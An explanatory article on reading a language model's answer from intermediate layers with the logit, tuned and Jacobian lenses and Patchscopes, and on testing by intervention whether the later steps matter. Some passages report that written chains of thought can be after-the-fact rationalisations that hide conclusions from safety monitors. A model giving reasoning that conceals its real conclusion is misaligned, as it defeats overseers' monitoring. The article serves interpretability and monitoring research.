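# Reading a model's answer before it has finished computing, and testing whether the remaining steps are needed

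## What does it mean to read an answer from an unfinished computation?

A language model continues text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It produces each token through a long series of calculations on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The calculations run in a fixed order, so a researcher can record the vector at any point and convert it into a guess at the answer. This guess often matches what the model goes on to write. The researcher can then ask how early the match appears and whether the remaining calculations affect the answer, two questions that people have tended to treat as one.

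### How a transformer produces a token

Most large language models are *transformers*, neural networks built from a stack of many similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out their arithmetic step by step. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is a convenient example because it is small by current standards but has the same basic design.

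GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and stores a vector of 1,600 numbers, called an *embedding*, for each one. The model first looks up the embedding of every token in the input and adds a vector that marks the token's position in the text. This gives one vector per position, and 48 layers then revise these vectors one after another.

Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. For a given position it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors found there in proportion to the weights. It cannot reach forward to later positions. The *feed-forward network* works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry and multiplies by a second learned matrix. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update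 and adds it on:

$$m^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = m^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FeedForward}^{(\ell)}\big(m^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the *hidden state*, the model's vector for one token position after layer $\ell$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for that position halfway through the layer.

Because the updates add up, the hidden state after layer 20 equals the original embedding plus everything the first 20 layers have added at that position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the *residual stream*, which is now the usual name. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. That result stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw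 hints that some components do cancel earlier material. An answer that is present after layer 20 may therefore be gone by the final layer.

After the last layer, three operations turn the hidden state into a prediction. A final normalisation rescales it; the standard version subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. The *unembedding*, a matrix $W_U$ with one column for each vocabulary token, then produces one score per token. These scores are the *logits*. Last, the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

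$$z = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h^{(L)}\big)\,W_U, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $z$ the list of logits and $p_v$ the probability of token $v$. With a vocabulary of only three words, and logits of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Perth, the probabilities come out at 67%, 24% and 9%. The model takes the top token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. The prediction comes from the last position in the text, which, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, is the only one where attention can draw on the entire input.

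Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, picture the whole run as a grid with a column for every token and a row for every layer. For Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google, the grid has 34 rows and each cell holds 2,560 numbers. Early reading is possible because all the cells in a model have the same width, so the unembedding can be applied to a vector from a middle layer as easily as to one from the last. Whether the resulting scores mean anything has to be tested. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and found that the middle layers often gave a fairly good guess at the next token, which the later layers then refined. The blogger also warns that such a reading shows only part of what a hidden state contains.

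### Three places to look before the end

One place to read an answer early is between layers, while the model is still working on a single token. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) traces this in recall tasks, such as naming the capital of Poland. Nothing relevant appears in the first several layers. Then the subject of the question, Poland, becomes the top guess, a layer somewhat past the middle abruptly changes it to the answer, Warsaw, and the prediction stays the same through the remaining layers. A reading between layers yields only one token, so an answer of several tokens takes several passes through the model. Experimenters often avoid this by choosing short answers; Zahedi and colleagues kept only items whose words are single tokens.

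Some models reason for several steps without producing any text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Coconut. At each *latent step*, such a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input embedding instead of choosing a word. After a number of these steps, it returns to ordinary text and gives its answer. Each latent step runs through every layer, so a 32-layer model that takes six latent steps runs through 192 layers before it starts the pass that produces the first visible word.

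The vectors between latent steps are a second kind of intermediate state. Coconut's training does not score the words these vectors would decode to, and the vectors are not meant to map back to language. But Hao and colleagues note that one can still inspect them by applying the unembedding and the softmax.

The remaining place to read an early answer is in written reasoning. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and the computation is unfinished when this text breaks off partway. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) took such partial texts from two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and tried to recover the model's eventual answer to a multiple-choice question. One method used a *probe*, a small trained classifier that predicts the final answer from the hidden states so far. Another method, *forced answering*, cut the reasoning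 short and made the model pick an option immediately. They also had a different language model read each partial text and report whether the words already pointed to a final answer, to measure what an ordinary reader could tell at that point.

These places are nested, because every written token and every latent step requires a pass through the layers. Someone who studies a long chain of thought can therefore choose both a sentence and a layer at which to look. Depending on where they look, "the rest of the computation" may be a dozen layers, a few latent steps or several paragraphs of text.

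### When the answer is readable, and whether the rest matters

Suppose someone asks a 32-layer model for the capital of Australia. An observer takes the hidden state at the last position after layer 20 and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it, a method called the logit lens. The top guess is Canberra, which is also the answer the model gives twelve layers later.

One question is when the answer became *decodable*, meaning that a stated readout recovers it from an intermediate state better than a stated baseline. A *readout* is any procedure that turns an intermediate state into a predicted answer without changing the model's run. Claims about when an answer became decodable must specify the readout, because different readouts can first recover the answer at different layers. When Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the country that contains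 the Sydney Opera House, the logit lens ranked Canberra first from layer 27 of 34. Another readout, which accounts for the average effect of the later layers on a vector, did so at layer 25.

A readout also needs a baseline. It might rank names of capitals highly whenever a question mentions a capital, and so seem to work without having recovered anything about the particular question. Zahedi and colleagues therefore also counted how often a plausible wrong answer, such as Lisbon when the right one was Madrid, reached the top in the same way.

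A readout can be designed to recover either the model's final answer or the correct answer. Boppana and colleagues predict the answer the model will give, right or wrong. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, look for the earliest latent step from which the correct answer can be decoded. The two targets are the same on questions the model gets right. On the others, the correct answer might be decodable halfway through but no longer decodable at the end.

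The other question is whether the model's answer depends on layers 21 to 32. In the example, the observer only copied a vector, so all of those layers ran as usual. Testing this dependence requires an *intervention*, which means removing, replacing or altering a state or step and letting the rest of the computation run. If the answer changes, the step was a *needed step* under that intervention. We specify the intervention when we call a step needed, just as we specify the readout when we call an answer decodable, because deleting a layer's update and swapping in an update from another prompt can give different results.

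A readout is an observation of the model, while an intervention changes something in it, and neither result implies the other. Zahedi and colleagues warn that a word can appear in a readout even though the model doesn't use it, and that the model can rely on a word that doesn't appear in the readout.

For latent steps, Li and colleagues distinguished when a solution becomes available from which steps it causally depends on, and they tested each separately. To test availability, they stopped the latent run after a given step and decoded an answer there. To test dependence, they overwrote a single step with zeros, let the later steps proceed and checked whether the final answer changed.

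The distinction between decodability and causal relevance is older than latent-step models. Belinkov's 2022 survey of probing already listed them as separate properties. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026), which cites that survey, objects to the common habit in work on written reasoning of treating a successful answer probe as evidence that the model has decided. Everyday verbs encourage this habit. Saying that a model "knows" or "has decided" its answer at layer 20 suggests that the answer is settled and the last twelve layers merely carry it out, whereas "decodable" means only that a readout can recover the answer at that layer.

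### Why people want to know

The most practical reason to read an answer early is to save time and energy, which a large model uses on every layer and every token. Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a reasoning chain only make the text fluent, although the model uses nearly the same amount of computation on each. Stopping the Canberra run at layer 20 would skip three eighths of the layers.

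The possible saving is larger with written reasoning. Boppana and colleagues stopped generation once their probe was confident enough, which cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with similar accuracy. An engineer can use this method without understanding what the omitted steps would have done, as long as the shortened run gives an equally good answer. The gap between 80% and 30% suggests that how much can be cut without losing accuracy depends heavily on the task.

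Another reason to read answers early is to check whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chain of thought turned out to be a rationalisation after the fact, although users tend to take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. If a readout recovers the answer before the model has written any reasoning, that alone is weak grounds for suspicion, because the written steps may still have corrected or secured the answer. Testing whether they did requires an intervention. Zahedi and colleagues found many answers readable before the reasoning began, but say they have not shown that the model uses these early answers.

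Some safety proposals depend on monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions or faulty logic, but this fails when the text leaves out a conclusion. Boppana and colleagues found that on easy recall questions, their probe recovered the final answer from the hidden states far earlier than the second language model could find it in the text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes internal patterns that are also relevant to monitoring. Once "France" becomes active in them, Claude can go on to supply the country's capital, currency or continent.

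Someone looking for conclusions that a model hasn't stated can use a readout as a reason to look more closely, even before anyone has tested whether the information it shows affects the model's output. Some readouts will be false alarms, because a hidden state can encode a word that never affects the output.

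## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens turn a middle layer into a prediction?

The logit lens and the tuned lens both apply a model's final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state at a middle layer. They differ in what they substitute for the remaining layers.

### Setting the later updates to zero

Let $u^{(k)}$ stand for everything layer $k$ adds to the hidden state, from attention and the feed-forward network together. The last hidden state is then the state after layer $\ell$ plus all the updates that follow, and the model's logits are

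$$z = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u^{(k)}\Big)\,W_U$$

This is still the full calculation, with the running sum written in two parts. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from it by setting every later update to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big) = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)\,W_U$$

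The model still runs to its last layer. Stopping it at layer $\ell$ and using the prediction from that layer as the output would be early-exit decoding.

A miniature model illustrates the arithmetic. Its hidden states have two numbers, its vocabulary has three tokens, and it has no normalisation. The unembedding holds the vector (2, 0) for Paris, (1, 1) for Rome and (0, 2) for "the". The logit lens computes a token's logit by multiplying the state by the token's vector entry by entry and adding the products. If the prompt asks for the capital of France and the state after a middle layer is (1, 2), the logits are 2 for Paris, 3 for Rome and 4 for "the". The top prediction is therefore "the", with a probability of 0.67.

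Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare two candidate tokens. The log of the ratio of their probabilities equals the dot product of the normalised state and the difference between their unembedding vectors. For Paris and "the", that difference is (2, −2). Its dot product with the state (1, 2) is −2, so "the" has the higher logit by 2. A researcher comparing two candidates can therefore follow one number from layer to layer.

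In models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, normalisation divides the state by its overall size and applies a fixed weight to each entry. By the same formula, the division multiplies all the gaps between token scores by the same factor. This keeps the tokens in the same order but makes the probabilities more or less extreme, so a lens that omitted the division could give the right top token with the wrong confidence.

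### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist tested the lens on GPT-2 using part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, and the next ones gave words of roughly the right grammatical type or register. After "an aut", an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first showed "million" and then settled on a comma. The text continued with "billion", but the readings converge on GPT-2's own final prediction, which was the comma.

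Looking only at the top guess understates how close the middle layers are to the final prediction. When nostalgebraist plotted the final prediction's rank at each layer, that rank was usually near the top of the vocabulary by the middle of the network, even where another word ranked first.

The input tokens, by contrast, disappeared from the top guesses almost at once. After the first layer, the decoded distribution already resembled the final output more than the input, although one might expect a gradual change across the layers. Two readers suggested also measuring the difference from the input's side, and the jump looked smaller on that measure. Many input tokens kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, too low to notice in a list of top guesses but far from the bottom.

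One prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma", went on to another sentence and then repeated the phrase up to the word "say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the logit lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. The model must have carried enough information about the earlier word to copy it. The first "plasma" stayed unusually high in the rankings at its own position, and nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising words so that later layers can retrieve them. This guess does not easily explain why the fragments "G" and "PT" in the abstract did not stay high in the rankings, although they also appeared there for the first time.

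A network could rotate its vectors at every layer, perform the same computation as GPT-2 and still produce gibberish under the logit lens. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't. Because each layer only adds to the running sum, directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next unless training gives a reason to change them. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a single large one. Both reasons suggest gradual change, and nostalgebraist notes that they don't explain why the input disappears so suddenly.

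The logit lens doesn't always carry over to other models. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it failed to recover useful information from GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI. A variant that kept the model's last layer only partly helped. Belrose and colleagues show a GPT-Neo example in which even this variant gives no interpretable prediction before layer 21.

### Replacing zero with something learned

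Zero is an arbitrary stand-in for the missing updates. If the later layers add much the same vector on every input, the unembedding has been receiving that vector throughout training, and a state without it is unlike anything the unembedding normally handles. Belrose and colleagues therefore begin by adding a learned offset $b_\ell$, one vector for each layer, to take the place of the average later update:

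$$\mathrm{LogitLens}\big(h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\big)$$

In the miniature model, suppose the later updates average (2, −1). Adding this to the middle state (1, 2) gives (3, 1). The logits become 6 for Paris, 4 for Rome and 2 for "the", and Paris is now the top guess with a probability of about 0.87.

This success is limited evidence that the lens can read an answer from the state, because the correction raises Paris by six logits relative to "the" on every prompt, whatever the state contains. Even a blank state of (0, 0) would come out as Paris, with logits of 4, 1 and −2. If the later layers added (0, 1) on this prompt, the model would finish at (1, 3) and output "the", but the lens would still show Paris. Checking the readout on questions with other answers would expose the problem, because an offset alone gives every question the same answer.

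An offset also can't help when a middle layer stores information along different directions from the last layer. Suppose the middle layer keeps in its second number what the last layer keeps in its first, and the reverse. A lens then has to swap the two numbers. The state (1, 2) becomes (2, 1), the logits are 4, 3 and 2, and Paris comes out on top without any offset. The general version of such a swap is a change of basis, which a matrix can carry out. Belrose and colleagues found that states do drift in this way from layer to layer, so they learn a matrix $A_\ell$ for each layer along with the offset:

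$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}\big) = \mathrm{LogitLens}\big(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\big)$$

Here $A_\ell h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector we get by applying the matrix to the state. Applying a matrix and then adding an offset is an *affine map*, and the paper calls each such map a translator.

### Training the tuned lens

To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues leave the language model as it is and adjust only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The loss is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the model's final distribution $p$ and the distribution $q$ from the lens, averaged over many tokens of text:

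$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The training loss is zero when the lens's distribution matches the model's output distribution, and it grows when the lens gives little probability to tokens the model considers likely. Every matrix starts as the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens before training. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and finishes within an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

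Reusing the model's own unembedding keeps the maps small. For the largest GPT-2, each matrix has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, about 2.6 million, while a separate unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning new unembeddings, but these needed many more training steps and often gave worse predictions.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output rather than the correct next word. Training on correct words could reward the lens for working out things that the model never works out, so its successes would be poor evidence about the model. Matching the final output avoids this problem, but the lens could still reach the answer in a different way from the model, because the loss measures only how closely their predictions match. The paper addresses this separately by erasing directions that influence the lens and measuring the effect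 on the model.

Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses by *perplexity*, which is lower when a predictor gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to an even choice among ten tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the model families they tested, which included models as large as GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters. Its results also varied less between separately trained models, and it produced sensible early predictions for GPT-Neo, on which the logit lens had failed.

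A translator also works outside the layer it was trained for. When Belrose and colleagues applied one layer's translator to a neighbouring layer of Pythia 12B, the loss rose only modestly, which suggests that adjacent layers use similar directions. They also applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B, with Vicuna's own unembedding, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the loss was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna itself, and on assistant conversations they found no significant difference. Researchers may therefore not need to train a new lens for each fine-tuned version of a model.

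### Letting the model decode its own state

The logit lens and the tuned lens both skip the later layers. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) instead decode a hidden state with the model's own layers, but on a different prompt. They run the original prompt and copy one hidden state. They then start running a second prompt, overwrite the state at one position and layer with the copy, and let this run finish. Its output is the reading. The method intervenes only in the second run, so it reads the original run without changing it.

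The experimenter chooses the second prompt, the model that runs it, the layer and position that receive the copied hidden state, and any map applied to the state first. Copying the state into the last layer without a map gives the logit lens, and applying an affine map first gives the tuned lens.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the next token using a prompt that encourages the model to repeat tokens. The prompt lists random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, with the copied state in the last slot. They tested it on four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters and counted how often the readout's top token matched the model's final one. They also measured *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the final distribution gives to the readout's top token. A wrong guess has lower surprisal if the model gave that token a high probability.

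From layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt beat the logit lens and their version of the tuned lens on all four models. In the first ten layers, every method did worse, and the tuned lens had a slight lead. Their tuned lens differed from the one described above because they fitted the affine map by linear regression to reproduce the last hidden state, rather than training it on the KL divergence from the final output. The comparison therefore does not show how the repetition prompt would perform against the original tuned lens.

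The more serious problem in working out when an answer appeared is that the later layers are still computing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the second run can add information that the copied state did not hold. Moving the state to a new prompt does keep out any further information from the original prompt. A successful reading therefore shows that the state and the rest of the second run were together enough to produce the answer.

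The added computation is clear with other prompts. To test what a state for "United States" contains, experimenters can place it in a prompt about the largest city in some country and see whether the model writes New York. The second run may work out the city from a state that supplies only the country. On twelve tasks of this kind, the method was significantly more accurate than a trained probe on six and significantly less accurate on one. The scoring favored the method, because an attempt counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens for at least one choice of receiving layer, while the probe had a single guess. The probes also had little training data, since six of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 examples.

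Unlike the other lenses, the method gives a reading in ordinary language. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B and asked for a description at successive layers. The first two layers produced descriptions of a country in the United Kingdom. Layer 4 produced a description of a royal title, and by layer 6 the description was of Diana herself, as the state incorporated more of the preceding words. A ranked list of next tokens would have shown little of this progression.

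### Averaging how the later layers respond

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, keep the single matrix per layer but obtain it without fitting it to the model's predictions. Their matrix comes from a *Jacobian*, a table of sensitivities that records how much each number in the final state moves when one nudges each number in the middle state slightly. They compute it for the final states at the same position $t$ and at every later position $t'$, then average over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

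$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}\big) = \mathrm{LogitLens}\big(J_\ell h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. A small change to the middle state affects the final state at the same position directly, through the running sum, and also changes what the later layers add. The logit lens includes only the direct effect. The Jacobian lens also includes the later layers' typical response. Because it covers later positions too, it can show words that the model is likely to use further on. The averaging is meant to separate what a state generally leads the model to write from how the model uses that state in one particular prompt.

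Suppose that in the miniature model's later layers, the first number carries over unchanged, while each unit of the second adds, on average, one unit to the first and leaves half a unit in the second. The state (1, 2) becomes (3, 1), and Paris again has a logit of 6. The Jacobian lens has no offset that could supply an answer by itself, so this time the blank state (0, 0) stays blank and gives all three tokens the same logit.

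Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They used six sets of prompts that require an intermediate word found in neither the question nor the answer. In one prompt, the answer was "red" and the unstated middle step was "Mars". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only fragments of words below layer 58 (counting the whole model as 100 layers). The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, which kept "Mars" out of first place.

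Across all six sets, the Jacobian lens recovered the hidden words most reliably, though sometimes by only a modest margin over the logit lens. The tuned lens did worst because it is trained to predict the model's output, so it shows the likely output early and skips the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset. As with the blank state in the miniature model, that part of the prediction doesn't depend on the input.

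They also tested by intervention whether the model uses the directions that the Jacobian lens identifies. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers. When they swapped the spider component of the states for the corresponding ant component, the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new middle step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

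The order reverses when the lenses are scored on how often they match the model's actual next token. The tuned lens is the most accurate at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is less accurate than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard the Jacobian lens's lower agreement as a strength because they want to expose intermediate steps. They also chose prompts that suit this aim, in which the intermediate word differs from the output. The evidence favours the tuned lens for forecasting the final token from a middle layer, as long as the forecast doesn't have to reflect how the model gets there.

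The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form the lens doesn't detect.

### Choosing the layer at which an answer appears

Each of these readouts produces a distribution over tokens at every layer. Saying when an answer became decodable also requires a rule for picking one layer. An invented eight-layer run with a three-word vocabulary shows how much the rule matters. The model's final answer is Paris, and the KL divergence uses natural logarithms.

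| Layer | Paris | Rome | "the" | Rank of Paris | KL divergence from final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

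Depending on the criterion, the answer in this run appears as early as a quarter of the way through or as late as just before the end. Paris first enters the top two tokens at layer 2. It becomes the top token at layer 3, but Rome overtakes it at layer 4, and Paris stays on top only from layer 5 onward. Its probability reaches one half at layer 6, and the whole distribution comes within a KL divergence of 0.05 of the final one at layer 7.

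Using the first layer where a token ranks first is risky when there are many layers, because the token may rank first at just one of them by chance. Requiring it to stay first in all later layers avoids this problem, but that rule can be applied only after the run has finished. It also doesn't work for a middle step such as "Mars", which the final answer later replaces. Gurnee and colleagues therefore counted a middle step as recovered if it was among the top few tokens at any layer.

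A probability threshold depends on both the order of the tokens and how well the lens's confidence matches the model's. The KL divergence compares probabilities across the entire vocabulary, so it can stay high after the top token has settled if the lens and the model assign different probabilities to lower-ranked tokens. Swapping the two distributions also changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Readers of *interpreting GPT* raised this point about the post's plots.

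Even with the rule fixed, the choice of lens can change the result. Belrose and colleagues compared *prediction depth*, the layer after which the top token stops changing, with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its prediction for each example. They expected that examples learned late would also need more layers. With the tuned lens, the two measures rose together on all eleven tasks they report. The relation was weaker with the logit lens on eight of them. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so on that task the logit lens tended to show examples learned later in training settling in earlier layers.

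## When do these readouts show an answer too early, too late or not at all?

A readout can miss an answer that later layers can already use, and so show it too late or not at all. It can also show an answer too early, either because it ranks a token highly for reasons unrelated to the question or because it computes the answer itself from information the model hasn't combined yet.

### Answers that the logit lens finds late or misses

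The logit lens does not correct for how directions drift between a middle layer and the last one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this a critical limitation. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the middle layers can differ because only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

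Belrose and colleagues measured this drift in Pythia 12B. For each layer, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the hidden state varies across inputs and which entries vary together. Layers further apart had less similar matrices. The final layer's matrix often differed sharply even from those just before it, so a reading taken near the end of the model may still be unreliable.

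Some entries also vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two of these *rogue dimensions* appear at layer 4 and dominate the table. They can disturb the lens through the final normalisation, which divides a state by its overall size. A state with the entries 1, −1, 1, −1 and 100 has an overall size of about 45, so the division shrinks the first four entries to about 0.02 in size and leaves the last at 2.2. The token scores then depend almost entirely on one number. The normalisation also has a learned weight for each entry, but training fits those weights to the sizes that entries have at the end of the model, where an outlier may be larger, smaller or gone. Belrose and colleagues still found a smooth drift from layer to layer after removing the two outliers, so outliers are only part of the problem.

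The logit lens failed on GPT-Neo, and Belrose and colleagues also had trouble using it on BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top guess was often the input token itself. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", the lens would show "is". This probably happens because the running sum starts from the input's embedding, and both models use the same table of vectors for embedding and unembedding. A state that still consists mostly of its embedding then gives its own token the highest score. But sharing the table can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 shares it too and its input tokens drop out of the top guesses almost at once. Whatever the cause, a readout that repeats the input token is not evidence that the state lacks the answer.

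In 2026, Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compared the timing of the logit lens with that of an intervention. He was replying to another researcher's experiment on how Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, multiplies. The prompts looked like "For example 7x24=168", and the model writes each digit as a separate token. Batson recorded the hidden states at the equals sign and the digits in every layer. He then replaced the states in one run with states corresponding to a different answer and let the remaining layers finish. He tried three kinds of replacement: the average over all problems with a given digit in a given place, the average over all problems with the same full answer, and the states from a single problem.

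At layer 20, the model very rarely gave the patched-in answer. The probability of that answer rose over layers 22 to 24 and had levelled off by layer 24 in all three versions, when the logit lens readout had barely begun to change. Relying on the lens would therefore place the answer too late in this model. Batson suggested that a change of basis might reveal the answer earlier. By layer 24, the states at these positions already determined which answer the model would give, but the last four layers still ran after each patch and may have contributed to computing it. The comparison is also informal and covers a single task.

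The usual remedy for late readings is to train or compute a map for each layer, but it is less clear how much this recovers on current models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which copies a state into a second prompt and lets the model decode it. On 8,864 reasoning steps from three models and seven benchmarks, the two methods agreed about 76% of the time at middle layers on whether the state favoured the correct answer. In almost all of the other 24%, Patchscopes detected the correct answer and the logit lens did not.

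The paper counts those steps as answers that the lens missed, although the second run may have computed some of them itself. The paper also trained a tuned lens, which agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of readings in all four combinations of model and benchmark tested. If the logit lens had missed a quarter of the answers only because of a change of basis, a well-trained affine map should have recovered many of them. But the tuned lens's maps were trained on only 30 examples, very few for matrices with millions of entries, so they may have stayed close to the logit lens.

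The Jacobian lens can also miss an answer because it averages the later layers' response over many texts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. Suppose a direction in the middle state raises the score of "Rome" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the lens shows nothing even in contexts where the direction decides the answer.

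A map can also come from the wrong version of a model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for named entities in the hidden states of models that give way to a majority. The available Jacobian lens for Gemma came from the base model, so for its main results the paper computed a new one on the version trained to follow instructions. It kept the old lens as a second readout.

### Tokens that rank high for the wrong reason

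A lens may favour certain tokens on every input. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once under the lens and once under the model's final output. An unbiased lens would give the same averages, even if it differed from the final output on individual prompts. The KL divergence between the two sets of averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. Four bits means that the lens understates the model's usual tokens by a typical factor of 16. The same divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits.

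With a bias this large, a token can rise in the rankings from layer to layer on every prompt just because the lens becomes less biased towards the last layer. Belrose and colleagues point out that anyone who knew the direction of the bias could bet against the lens and expect to profit. A rational observer's beliefs shouldn't shift in a predictable direction, so we can't treat the successive readings as a model revising its beliefs.

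One remedy is to subtract the token's average score at the same layer over unrelated questions. The tuned lens, whose offset does something similar, had much lower bias in the same test. But low bias alone is weak evidence that a readout is good, because a readout that ignored the hidden state and always reported each token's average frequency would have no bias.

The Jacobian lens is also biased towards certain tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to decode what fine-tuning had changed in a model's weights, in twelve settings where they knew which word a good readout should show. Compared with the logit lens, it improved that word's median rank across layers in ten settings. It rarely improved the word's rank in a list that combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. Requiring a token to appear at several layers would therefore not screen out these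 unrelated tokens.

Scoring an answer by its first token alone, as *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for open-ended questions, can also produce false hits. If the answer is "New York" and the state favours "New Delhi", the token "New" counts as a success. *Silent Dissent* uses the first token of each main word in a name, leaving out words such as "University" and "Republic". It then removes any token shared by two of the entities it is comparing, and drops a case if no tokens remain. It gives each name the best rank among its words, so longer names have more chances of a hit, and a fair comparison needs a wrong name of similar length.

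Word fragments can be hard to interpret even without a rival answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe a run in which the Jacobian lens showed "black" when the relevant concept was "blackmail". Their experimental remedy, the template lens, covers about 12,700 whole words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages and computed the direction that best separated them from the states for other words. The template lens showed "blackmail" in the first example. In another prompt, it showed the unstated step "photosynthesis", where the Jacobian lens had shown only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues say that the template lens shares some of the tuned lens's faults.

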